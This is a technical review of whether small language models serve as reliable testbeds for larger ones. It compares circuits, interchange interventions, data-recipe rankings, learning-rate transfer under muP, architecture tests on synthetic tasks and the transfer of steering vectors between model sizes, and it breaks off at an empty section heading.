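Two models can share features and still combine them differently. Comparing their circuits is meant to reveal such differences. To find a circuit, the researcher gives the model an input and a corrupted version that calls for a different answer. For example, the next word in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary", but replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the answer to "John". The researcher then estimates, for each connection, how much the output would change if that connection carried its activity from the corrupted sentence. The circuit is the smallest set of connections with large estimated effects that can do the task nearly as well as the whole model when all other connections carry activity from the corrupted sentence.

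The strongest evidence that circuits persist across model sizes comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues' *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They extracted circuits from Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. Their four tasks were finding the right name in sentences like the one above, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, completing a range of years with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. For each model, they kept the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

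In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after the first 2 billion training tokens, regardless of model size. Heads that copy the correct name appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues also worked out the algorithm for the name task. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to steer attention away from it, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name into the answer. To measure how much each step depended on the expected heads, they disabled those heads and compared the damage with the damage from disabling everything that could affect the step. In the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, disabling the expected heads generally did more than 50 percent as much damage, and more than 70 percent for the final step.

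The details changed more, with larger models using more parts for the same task. The 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the others used to detect repeated names. Parts also changed during a single training run. One head in that model began copying names after 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, while other heads took over and performance held steady. A researcher could use the small model to predict that a larger Pythia model has name-mover heads, but not which heads or how many.

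This is good evidence that the models compute the same way inside, but it covers only one algorithm in one model family. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and they warn that harder tasks can be solved by more algorithms and might show a different pattern. Model families already differ in some ways. Attention heads that suppress repeated words hurt performance on the name task in the model where researchers first described the circuit, but improved it in Pythia.

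### Different algorithms for the same task

The best-known evidence against assuming a shared algorithm comes from tiny networks that learn modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that networks trained on the same sums learn different algorithms depending on settings such as the strength of the attention mechanism. Both algorithms in the title start by placing the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock.

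In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the two numbers' angles, x and y, by multiplying their coordinates, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. In the Pizza algorithm, it averages the two points instead. The midpoint lies in a direction halfway between the two angles, which is enough to work out the sum. Its distance from the centre is |cos((x − y)/2)|, which is zero for opposite numbers such as 3 and 9 on a clock face. The midpoint then has no direction, so the network has to rely on other circles on which the numbers are spaced differently.

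Both algorithms give the right answers, and both need the numbers arranged in circles. Comparing features could therefore find a match between models that use different algorithms. For example, Huang and colleagues' count of Fourier modes shows whether a model has the features needed for modular addition, but not which of the two algorithms it uses. The networks in *The Clock and the Pizza* show that identical training data and perfect scores don't guarantee the same computation. However, these networks are far simpler than a language model, and their differences came from settings and initial weights rather than from scale alone.

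### Swapping internal states

Swapping an internal state between two runs tests what the state does as well as where it is. Suppose a researcher thinks a model adds three numbers by first storing the sum of the first two. Given 2 + 3 + 4, it should store 5, and given 5 + 1 + 7, it should store 6. If the researcher copies the state thought to hold this sum from the second run into the first, the answer should change from 9 to 10. The share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy. If a small and a large model both score near 1 for the same algorithm, they respond to these swaps in the same way.

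Swaps and deletions can mislead if they simply damage the model. In Yavuz (2026), *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Qwen3-0.6B had to pick the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had practically no effect. But there was no sign that the selected neurons carried anything about a particular country. Their values were nearly the same for every question, so copying in values from questions about other countries changed nothing. The model needed only the constant signal. If the same deletion had lowered the margin in a larger model, we would have learned nothing from the match about how either model recalls capitals.

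Yavuz then used two-step questions, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The experiment replaced the activity of 12 neurons with their activity from a run on the first step alone, whose answer is France. Qwen3-1.7B then began its answer with the intermediate answer ("France" instead of "Paris") in 9 of 11 cases, Llama-3.2-1B in 9 of 11, and Gemma-3-1B in 8 of 10. Much of this effect was disruption, since copying in activity from an unrelated question typically removed 85 to 92 percent of the margin. Without this control, all three models, which come from different developers, would appear to pass the strictest grade. A fair comparison between a testbed and its target needs the control in both models.

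The most direct form of the test moves a state from one model into another. Cárdenas Piepereit tried this with Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, training a small network to translate one model's states into another's. On new questions, the translated state was closer to the correct state than to any of 19 others in 45 to 50 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent by chance. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translated state into the receiving model while it generated 25 tokens, and checked whether the text resembled the original question more than the other 19. Each pair of models had 30 trials, three for each of ten questions, and a control in which the inserted state came from a different question.

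| Sending model → receiving model | Successes with the right state | Successes with a wrong state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Only the first pair met the criterion that Cárdenas Piepereit had set in advance, with a p-value of 0.047 after correction for the three tests. That result is weaker than it looks, because three trials on the same question are not independent. The outputs counted as successes were also rarely correct answers. For example, after receiving the state for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle.

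The failures with Mistral are hard to interpret. The translated states matched Mistral's own states as well as they matched Phi-3-mini's, so similar representations did not guarantee a similar effect. But the insertion may have been at the wrong layer, or the compressed version of Mistral may have been too sensitive to it. Inserting Mistral's own states into Mistral would show whether the method works there at all. The paper is best read as a pilot, since it has one author, who directed AI agents that ran the experiments and drafted the text. Its models come from different developers, which makes transferring states between them harder than between a target model and a testbed built from the same recipe.

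### One model, many explanations

Comparing mechanisms assumes that each model has a mechanism to compare. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria pick out a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each could be read as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates. Swaps did not identify a single algorithm either. They tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of locating them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

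This is the problem of identification, and it can lead an analyst to miss a real similarity or find a false one. Suppose two identical networks each have 85 equally good circuits. If an analyst picks one at random from each, the picks have only a 1 in 85 chance of matching, so the networks will probably look different. But an analyst who searches for a match is likely to find one even between networks that differ a good deal.

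It is unclear how the problem changes with scale. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that started from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. The median fell as networks had to learn more logic gates at once, up to about four. A frontier model is much larger than these networks but also does much more, so its size would tend to raise the number of explanations and its range of tasks would tend to lower it.

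Language models have this problem too. In Yavuz's two-step questions, a few neurons could often reproduce the effect of the full group of 12. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. This was more common when the model was less sure of its answer. Yavuz calls that pattern exploratory, but if it holds, a small testbed that is less sure than its target would also have more alternative mechanisms.

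The choice of analysis also adds variation. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small and the name task under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published practice. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their connections. About 48 percent of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44 percent in late ones. Among circuits of the same size, 27 percent of pairs disagreed about this, compared with 38 percent for random circuits, so the method finds something real. But a researcher who analysed a testbed and its target with different defensible settings could not attribute a mismatch to the models.

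Mahale and Tigges and colleagues could both be right, though their results seem to conflict. Tigges and colleagues, who found a stable algorithm for the same task, used one procedure throughout and compared the roles of heads, which can stay the same when the connections differ. They also started from an algorithm already known from another model and measured how much it explained in Pythia. It scored 50 to 70 percent for some steps, so other mechanisms could be at work alongside it, and these might differ between model sizes.

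In a sound comparison, researchers would therefore decide on the whole analysis before anyone sees the results, apply it to both models, and repeat it on the target alone with other seeds and other reasonable settings. The repeats show how much the target's results vary between runs, which is needed to calculate the excess distance.

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful, as long as it supports prediction and control. A researcher who only wants to know whether disabling a certain type of head will stop a behaviour in the target can test exactly that. Rival explanations are a bigger problem for someone who wants to claim that the testbed and the target work the same way.

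### How far the comparisons have reached

| Study | Models | Behaviours | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters | Four simple language tasks | Circuits in one family |
| Huang and colleagues | OLMo, 4 million to 4 billion | Two artificial tasks | Features in one family |
| Yavuz | Three models of 1 to 1.7 billion | Two-step factual questions | Swaps within each model |
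| Cárdenas Piepereit | Three models of 0.5 to 7 billion | Short factual questions | Swaps between models |

None of these comparisons includes a frontier model. Tigges and colleagues ran the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on their tasks but left out the circuit analysis because it required too much compute, and Cárdenas Piepereit had no access to the internal states of frontier models. Yavuz describes a demonstration on a somewhat larger open model, Qwen3-32B, in which the interpretability company Goodfire changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* by removing 18 neurons, but the demonstration did not compare it with a smaller model. A frontier developer could run the whole comparison, as it could the scaling-curve test.

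The behaviours are also ones that small models can perform. If only frontier models have an ability, the testbed has no circuit for it to compare with theirs, unless someone first gives the testbed that ability by other means.

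## Does changing the training recipe have the same effect at both sizes?

Developers mostly use small models to make choices, such as which text to train on or which architecture to adopt. They need to know whether a change that helps the small model also helps the large one, which they can test directly by making the change at both sizes. Whether the two models share a circuit matters little for this purpose.

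### The paired experiment

The experiment needs four groups of runs, with small and large models each trained with and without the change. At each size, the treatment effect τ is the average result with the change minus the average without it. The rest of the recipe stays fixed, except for settings that are adjusted for size by a rule chosen in advance.

Suppose adding mathematical text to the training data raises a small model's test score from 40 to 42 and a large model's from 60 to 61. The effects agree in sign, because both scores rise, but not in magnitude. If researchers test several changes, the effects can also agree in ranking, meaning the order of the changes from best to worst is the same at both sizes.

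Seed noise makes agreement in magnitude much harder to establish than agreement in sign. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s, and each group has n runs, each effect has a standard error of s√(2/n), and the difference between the two effects has a standard error of 2s/√n. With s = 1 and three runs per group, these standard errors are about 0.8 and 1.2 points. The small model's gain of 2 points is then fairly secure, but the 1-point difference between the sizes could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error of that difference to 0.5 would take 16 runs per group, which means 32 runs of the large model. Most researchers therefore test only whether the effects agree in sign or ranking.

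### Decision accuracy

The usual measure of agreement in ranking is decision accuracy, the share of pairs of recipes that small models put in the same order as large ones:

decision accuracy = (1/|P|) Σ 1[sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B)]

P is the set of all pairs of recipes, ŷ is a recipe's score at the small size, and y is its score at the large size. The bracket is 1 when the signs match and 0 when they don't. Random guessing gets half the pairs right on average.

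| Recipe | Small model's score | Large model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 64 |
| B | 32 | 60 |
| C | 28 | 58 |
| D | 26 | 55 |

These four invented recipes make six pairs. The small models rank every pair correctly except A–B, for a decision accuracy of 83 percent. A–B is the pair that matters most, because a developer who trains one large model on the recipe that did best in the small models will choose B over A and lose 4 points. If the small models had misranked C and D instead, decision accuracy would still be 83 percent, but the developer would have chosen A, the best recipe.

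### Ranking 25 collections of text

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the paired experiment for pretraining data on a larger scale than any earlier public study. They assembled 25 text collections from well-known sources such as C4, Dolma and FineWeb, including versions with code removed, duplicates deleted or low-quality pages filtered out. On each collection they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models. The full training run was 100 tokens per parameter, but to save compute they stopped the second and third seeds early at every size except the largest. They defined the correct order of two collections by the average scores of the three 1-billion-parameter models trained on each, across ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

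Comparing models with 150 million parameters gave the correct order for about 80 percent of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 collections, using roughly 2 percent of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter models. Decision accuracy, the share of pairs ordered correctly, rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. It hardly mattered whether the compute went into a finished small model or a partly trained larger one.

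Some of the errors probably come from variation in the target models. At the largest size, scores on most benchmarks varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some collections. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of three runs has a standard error of 1.2 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.6 points. If two collections differ by less than that on a benchmark, a second set of large runs might also reverse their order. The ten-benchmark average varies less, but near-ties among the 25 related collections still limit how accurate any small model could be.

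Results for individual benchmarks varied widely. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, very small models using a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute could rank the collections by their eventual scores. On HellaSwag, more compute made no difference until it passed a threshold. On BoolQ, the only models that did better than guessing were partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves.

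Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling curve to each collection at several sizes and comparing the extrapolated scores. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the collections at a single size. This is surprising, because a ranking at one size cannot show that one collection will overtake another as models grow. The fitted curves often crossed, but the researchers found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. For this kind of decision, a precise forecast of each score may be unnecessary, and errors in the forecast can lead to the wrong choice when two collections are close.

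### Why some benchmarks support decisions better than others

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) explains that a benchmark supports good decisions when scores differ more between recipes than they fluctuate within a run. The paper defines signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores. If 25 models' scores range from 30 to 36 and each model's score fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.6, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 6/0.6 = 10.

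Heineman and colleagues used the DataDecide models to compare this ratio with decision accuracy across benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio accounted for 63 percent of its variation.

Measuring noise between checkpoints of a single run takes little compute, but the bracket experiments showed that this noise is not the same as variation between seeds. Heineman and colleagues compared the two by training 20 models with 1 billion parameters, half with different initial weights and half with different data orders. Benchmarks that fluctuated more between checkpoints also varied more between runs (R² of 0.82 and 0.86), which justifies using checkpoints to find out which benchmarks are noisy.

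Small models rarely answer hard benchmark questions correctly, so their scores are mostly noise. A common remedy is to measure how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, in bits per byte, instead of scoring the model's own answers. The table shows what happened when Heineman and colleagues made this change. The ratios are for 1-billion-parameter models, and the decision accuracies measure how well 150-million-parameter models predict the larger models' ranking.

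| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science) | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuations) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
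| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |

The ratio is an imperfect guide to decision accuracy. SocialIQA's ratio in bits per byte is three times HellaSwag's, but its decision accuracy is lower. A high ratio means the measurement is clear at one size, but the order of the recipes can still change at another.

The large gain on mathematics needs careful interpretation. Heineman and colleagues' definition of decision accuracy applies the same measure to both sizes, so switching to bits per byte also changes what the small models have to predict. They now predict which collection will make a 1-billion-parameter model give more probability to a correct solution, rather than which will make it solve more problems. When Magnusson and colleagues changed only the small models' measure and kept the large models' usual scores as the target, decision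 accuracy rose from chance to about 80 percent on programming but stayed near chance on mathematics. Accuracy on mathematics exceeded 80 percent only when they changed the target as well. Whether the new target is justified is a question of construct validity, which Magnusson and colleagues leave open.

A smaller test can also be better than a larger one. When Heineman and colleagues kept only the 16 subjects with the best ratios from MMLU, a broad exam, decision accuracy rose by 2.6 points. Bad questions may be part of the reason. Twenty MMLU subjects have errors in at least 5 percent of their questions, and ten of those were among the 20 subjects with the worst ratios.

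They tested rankings of data only on models with up to 1 billion parameters. Their experiments with a 13-billion-parameter model tested how well a scaling curve predicts one recipe's scores, so those experiments don't show that small models can rank recipes for a model of that size.

### Rankings that change with the learning rate

The DataDecide experiments used the same training settings for all 25 collections at each size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that the best collection is the one that gives the lowest loss after the settings are tuned to suit it. Different collections need different settings, and at an AI company, one team usually chooses the data before another tunes the settings for the large run.

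They demonstrate the problem using two versions of DCLM, a web collection, which differ in how strictly the makers removed repeated text. They trained GPT-2 small on each version with three seeds, at two similar learning rates that practitioners might choose. At the lower rate, the original version gave better loss and benchmark scores. At the slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both. Batch size, weight decay and training length affected the rankings less.

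A single training step suggests why this happens. If a step with learning rate η follows the gradient g of the training loss, the loss on the validation text changes by approximately

Δ ≈ −η (g_val · g) + ½ η² gᵀHg

The first term measures how well a step that lowers the loss on the training text also lowers it on the validation text, whose gradient is g_val. The second term reflects the curvature of the loss, which H describes, and grows when a step overshoots. Suppose a step on collection A changes the validation loss by −1.0η + 20η², and a step on collection B changes it by −0.8η + 5η². At η = 0.001, A lowers the loss more, by 0.00098 against 0.00080. At η = 0.02, B lowers it more, by 0.014 against 0.012, because large steps on B overshoot less, even though A has the more useful text.

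Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. The small models then learn poorly, but the experimenter needs only their ranking. They base this on finding that a single model's loss at a tiny learning rate ranks collections in nearly the same order as its loss after full tuning, and that small and large models' rankings agree almost perfectly when both train at tiny rates. They also prove that tiny rates preserve the order for sufficiently wide random-feature models, which are much simpler than a transformer.

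To test the remedy, they made 23 collections that differed in sources, filtering and removal of duplicates, and tuned the large models separately for each one. The project took more than 20,000 training runs. They measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With GPT-2 Large as the target, the correlation for small models from three families was below 0.75 at their standard learning rates and above 0.92 at rates below 0.0001. With the largest target they tried, Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation exceeded 0.95.

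Wang and colleagues also measured regret, which is how much performance a developer loses by fully testing only the k recipes that rank highest on the small models. In the example with four recipes, the regret is 4 points for k = 1 and zero for k = 2, because the best recipe is among the top two. At standard learning rates, regret could exceed 0.25 in validation loss when k was small, but at tiny learning rates it was consistently low.

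The test may overstate how well the method works. At a tiny learning rate, a model's loss depends mainly on how closely the training text resembles the validation text. The validation text came from the Pile, a public collection, and ten of the 23 training collections were mixtures of the Pile's parts. But rankings on downstream benchmarks also improved, so resemblance to the Pile cannot fully explain the improvement.

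The two studies are consistent. DataDecide's decision accuracies apply to a developer who will keep the same settings at the large size, while Wang and colleagues' results apply to one who will retune them.

### Getting a signal about reasoning

Even with a good learning rate, a small model can be a misleading guide to larger ones if it can't do the task at all. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) show that a 1-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, drifted downward as it trained on more text, while larger models trained on the same text improved.

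The rBridge method scores a small model on how well it predicts a frontier model's written reasoning. The frontier model solves each problem step by step, and rBridge measures the small model's error on every token of the solution. It then multiplies each token's error by a weight based on the probability the frontier model gave that token, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Tokens that express a necessary step, such as taking a sum modulo 9, tend to get high weights, while tokens that affect only style or layout tend to get low ones.

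Koh and colleagues found that the text used for the comparison matters as much as the formula. Benchmarks often supply terse answers full of unusual formatting, and a small model assigns low probability to these however much it has learned. On five benchmarks, the small model's average error was about 75 percent lower on the frontier model's reasoning than on the benchmarks' answers.

Koh and colleagues tested rBridge on the 25 DataDecide collections, using models of 4 to 98 million parameters to predict how the collections would rank at 1.2 billion. The best decision accuracy was 80.8 percent, and rBridge needed 100 to 733 times less compute than the best alternative to reach the same levels of accuracy. But these figures are averages over only two benchmarks, ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Koh and colleagues left out MATH500 and other hard tests because even the 1.2-billion-parameter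 target models gave noisy scores on them, so the ranking experiment does not cover the kind of reasoning that motivated the method.

Koh and colleagues' experiments with targets of 13 and 32 billion parameters do include hard tests, but they varied only the amount of training data, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens, and used the same data mixture for all the models. Given a 1-billion-parameter model's rBridge score after a certain amount of training, they could predict the large model's benchmark score after the same amount to within about 1.3 to 1.5 points on average. This could help a developer decide whether to keep training. It is weaker evidence about which data to use, because both models usually improve with more training, so their scores will correlate. The closest they came to testing a change of recipe at a larger size was applying the fitted relation to one other data mixture,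 for a target of 7 billion parameters. The prediction error was low, but one extra mixture is little evidence that the method can rank many.

Bias is also possible, because a collection that contains text written by similar frontier models could make their phrasing easier to predict without teaching a small model to reason any better. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) studies the same 25 collections using other substitute measures and models as small as 4 million parameters, but its target models also have 1 billion parameters.

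### Hyperparameter transfer: a change with a known conversion rule

The maximal update parameterization (muP) converts a narrow model's best learning rate for use in a wide one. It is the clearest case of an intervention whose results in a small model carry over to a large one through a conversion rule, rather than being the same at both sizes.

The rule follows from how units in a hidden layer combine their inputs. Each unit multiplies its d inputs by d weights and sums the results. An optimizer such as AdamW changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. One update therefore shifts the sum by an amount proportional to η·d. If η stays at 0.01 while the width grows from 64 to 1,024, each update shifts the sum 16 times as far, and training may become unstable. Dividing η by 16 restores the original shift. muP also adjusts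 the initial weights and treats the first and last layers separately.

*Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026) gives the learning-rate rule for hidden layers as η = η_base · 64/d, where d is the model's width and 64 is the width of the smallest model. The researchers found the best base rate on a model with 0.5 million parameters, then tested a full grid of rates and widths with two seeds. The same base rate remained best at the larger widths for all three architectures.

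Here the experimenter knows in advance what the small result implies for the large model, and can check it with a few extra runs around the predicted value. The prediction gives the best setting but not how good the model will be at that setting. It also applies to only one recipe. If Wang and colleagues are right that each collection has its own best learning rate, a developer has to find the base rate again for each new collection before converting it.

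The known failure involves weight decay. In the standard version of AdamW, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. When muP divides η by 16, the decay per step also becomes 16 times weaker. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that in longer runs this stops the best learning rate from transferring well. For models of up to 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, it transferred well only with independent weight decay, which multiplies the weights by 1 − λ regardless of the learning rate.

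The paper also argues that independent weight decay works by overriding the reduction in updates that muP prescribes. If so, the rule gives the right learning rate partly for a reason that its theory does not include. Liu's second worry about toy models, that they may work for different reasons, therefore also applies to conversion rules. A developer who trusted the theory and used standard weight decay would have followed the rule for converting the learning rate and still got a poor result.

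Researchers have started to apply the approach to choices other than learning rates. In *σTransfer* (2026), a network of width 128 selected which news articles to label for training a network of width 2,048. The wide network's accuracy was only 0.0014 lower than when it selected the articles itself. The task was news classification, which is quite different from choosing pretraining data.

### Architectures and the case for synthetic tasks

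The weakness of small models also makes architectures hard to compare. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu argues that training small models on real text is the wrong way to compare architectures for reasoning. At a typical academic scale of 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, changing only the seed or the order of the data moved benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points, while the architectures differed by 1 or 2 points.

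More seeds would reduce that noise, but they would not help when the task is too hard for every model tested. Allen-Zhu gave the models the birth years of three people, stated that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Every model guessed. If two architectures are both guessing, their equal scores don't show which would learn to reason better.

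He instead trains models about as large as GPT-2 small on five artificial tasks, with as many examples as they need. In Depo, the model sees the links of a chain in random order and must name the item k steps after a given one, without writing out the steps. Brevo tests whether it can trace many dependencies at once. Capo measures how many facts about invented people a model can store per parameter, Mano tests arithmetic on stored facts, and Lano tests the parsing of an artificial grammar. Because the small models can learn these tasks, differences in how well they learn become visible.

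Allen-Zhu used these tasks to develop Canon layers, which add to each token's internal state a weighted sum of the states at that position and the three before it. Canon layers increased the number of steps a transformer could follow by 200 to 400 percent. They also helped linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory. Gated linear attention (GLA), one of the simplest linear models, caught up with more elaborate ones when given Canon layers.

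A later part of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) reports how well these findings held in larger models trained on real text. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens.

| Finding on synthetic tasks, up to 100 million parameters | Real text, 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Real text, 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
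|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Gain in all eight matched pairs |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches Gated DeltaNet, a more elaborate design | Match, but within the noise | Match up to 8 billion |
| Linear models retrieve information from the prompt poorly | Visible, but less convincing | Still visible at 8 billion |
| Linear models learn multi-step reasoning more slowly | All models near chance | Nearly all models near chance |

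Judging only by the 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, Canon layers appeared to do nothing for ordinary transformers (first row). With at least ten times as much text, the layers raised average benchmark scores by 0.8 to 1.5 points. The gain also appeared at 1.3 billion parameters, so model size did not cause it. The later runs used both more and better text, and Allen-Zhu can't say which made the difference.

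The synthetic tasks thus predicted the sign of several effects, and to some extent their ranking, but not their magnitude on real text. No rule stated in advance converts a 200 percent increase in reasoning depth into a 1-point gain on a benchmark. Even among the larger models, the magnitude of an effect at one size predicted its magnitude at larger sizes in one case but not in another. Transformers with Canon layers reached the plain transformers' final MMLU score with 25 percent fewer tokens at 1.3 billion parameters, 32 percent fewer at 3 billion and 28 percent fewer at 8 billion. For the improved version of GLA in these experiments, the saving fell from 62 to 40 to 24 percent across the same sizes.

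The comparison deserves some caution, because the person who proposed Canon layers also ran the tests. He trained each configuration at two or three learning rates and did not repeat the runs with new seeds. Still, the worst transformer with Canon layers beat the best one without them at every size, and both models in each matched pair trained on the same data in the same order.

The argument for synthetic tasks is hardest to assess in the last row of the table. At 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, transformers got about half of the two-step birth-year questions right, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. The other models remained near chance. Allen-Zhu takes this as further evidence that synthetic tasks reveal differences that don't show up in real text. But it also means that the large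 runs don't provide a check on the synthetic finding about multi-step reasoning. The synthetic tasks supply many examples of a skill that is rare in web text, so they measure how readily an architecture learns the skill when taught. It remains an assumption that this predicts what happens in a frontier model, which may see far more reasoning examples during training.

Allen-Zhu suggests that the same floor may contribute to the shrinking gains from new optimizers, if benchmarks at larger sizes mostly measure skills that models can learn with any reasonable optimizer. He does not report an experiment that tests this.

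Of these recipe comparisons, the architecture runs reach the largest size, 8 billion parameters, and each run at that size cost about $100,000. Repeating DataDecide's largest runs at that size, with 25 collections and three seeds each, would cost about $7.5 million, and the target models would still be far smaller than frontier models. Two open models with 535 and 975 billion parameters have since adopted short convolutions similar to Canon layers, but their adoption does not show how much the convolutions improve the models. The same limit applies to the large models trained with Muon.

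## Do steering and fine-tuning work the same way in small and large models?

Public experiments that change the training recipe for both the small and the large model have used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Changing a finished model takes far less compute, so researchers have run this version of the intervention test on models with up to 235 billion. They either fine-tune the model's weights or steer the model without changing them.

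### Carrying a steering vector into a larger model

As in the experiment with different Pythia seeds, a steering vector is the model's average activity on one set of prompts, P, minus its average on a contrasting set, N:

v = mean of h(x) over P − mean of h(x) over N

Here h(x) is the activity of one layer at the last token of prompt x. The researcher adds α·v to that layer's activity as the model generates text, where α sets the strength. A negative α shifts the behaviour in the opposite direction.

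A small model's vector usually has too few entries for a larger model, and copying fails even between two seeds of one recipe. The researcher therefore has to learn a map first. Both models read the same text, and a program fits a matrix A and an offset p that make this approximation as close as possible:

h_large(x) ≈ A·h_small(x) + p

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted a linear map from the hidden states of Gemma-2 2B to those of Gemma-2 9B. For the base models, they used ten million tokens of general text. The map's matrix has about 8 million entries.

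Suppose a small model's average activity is (3, 1) on polite prompts and (1, 2) on rude ones, so the difference v is (2, −1). If the map to the larger model copies both numbers and adds their sum as a third, v becomes (2, −1, 1). Any constant offset in the map cancels in the subtraction because both averages contain it.

Researchers also have to decide which layers of the two models correspond, and most pair layers at the same relative depth. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, tested this on 42 ordered pairs of models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. They reconstructed the activity in each layer of one model from a weighted mixture of the other's layers, and the reconstruction was less accurate when they allowed only one layer per mixture. A transfer may therefore fail because of the layer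 map rather than the testbed.

### Similar vocabularies at different sizes

One reason to expect transfer is that related models arrange their vocabularies in similar ways. Each token has an input vector, called its embedding, and an output vector, which the model compares with its final internal state to score that token. Some models use the same vector for both. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) took 20,000 tokens, measured the angle between every pair of their vectors in each model, and correlated these angles across models of the same family.

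Lee and colleagues found high correlations in vocabulary geometry among the GPT-2 models, and for the output vectors of the Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The correlations were low for the input vectors of the larger Llama models, which have separate input and output vectors, and across the Gemma 2 family. Yet Bello and colleagues transferred steering vectors between two Gemma 2 models, so transfer does not require similar vocabulary geometry.

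Lee and colleagues used this similarity to build a map between models without running any text through them. They fitted a matrix to the output vectors of 100,000 tokens and used it to transfer steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter model. The vectors were for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards. In most cases, changing the strength of a transferred vector had much the same effect on the 8-billion model's answers as changing the strength of a vector derived in that model. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) had earlier used a similar map to transfer a steering method from GPT-2 large to models with 124 million to 6 billion parameters.

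Lee and colleagues attribute the transfer to the way each transformer layer adds its result to a running total. Adding a token's output vector to the final total makes that token more likely, and a vector added earlier can still have this effect at the end. This explanation requires only that the two models score words in similar ways, not that they reach their decisions by similar steps.

### Borrowed vectors and native ones

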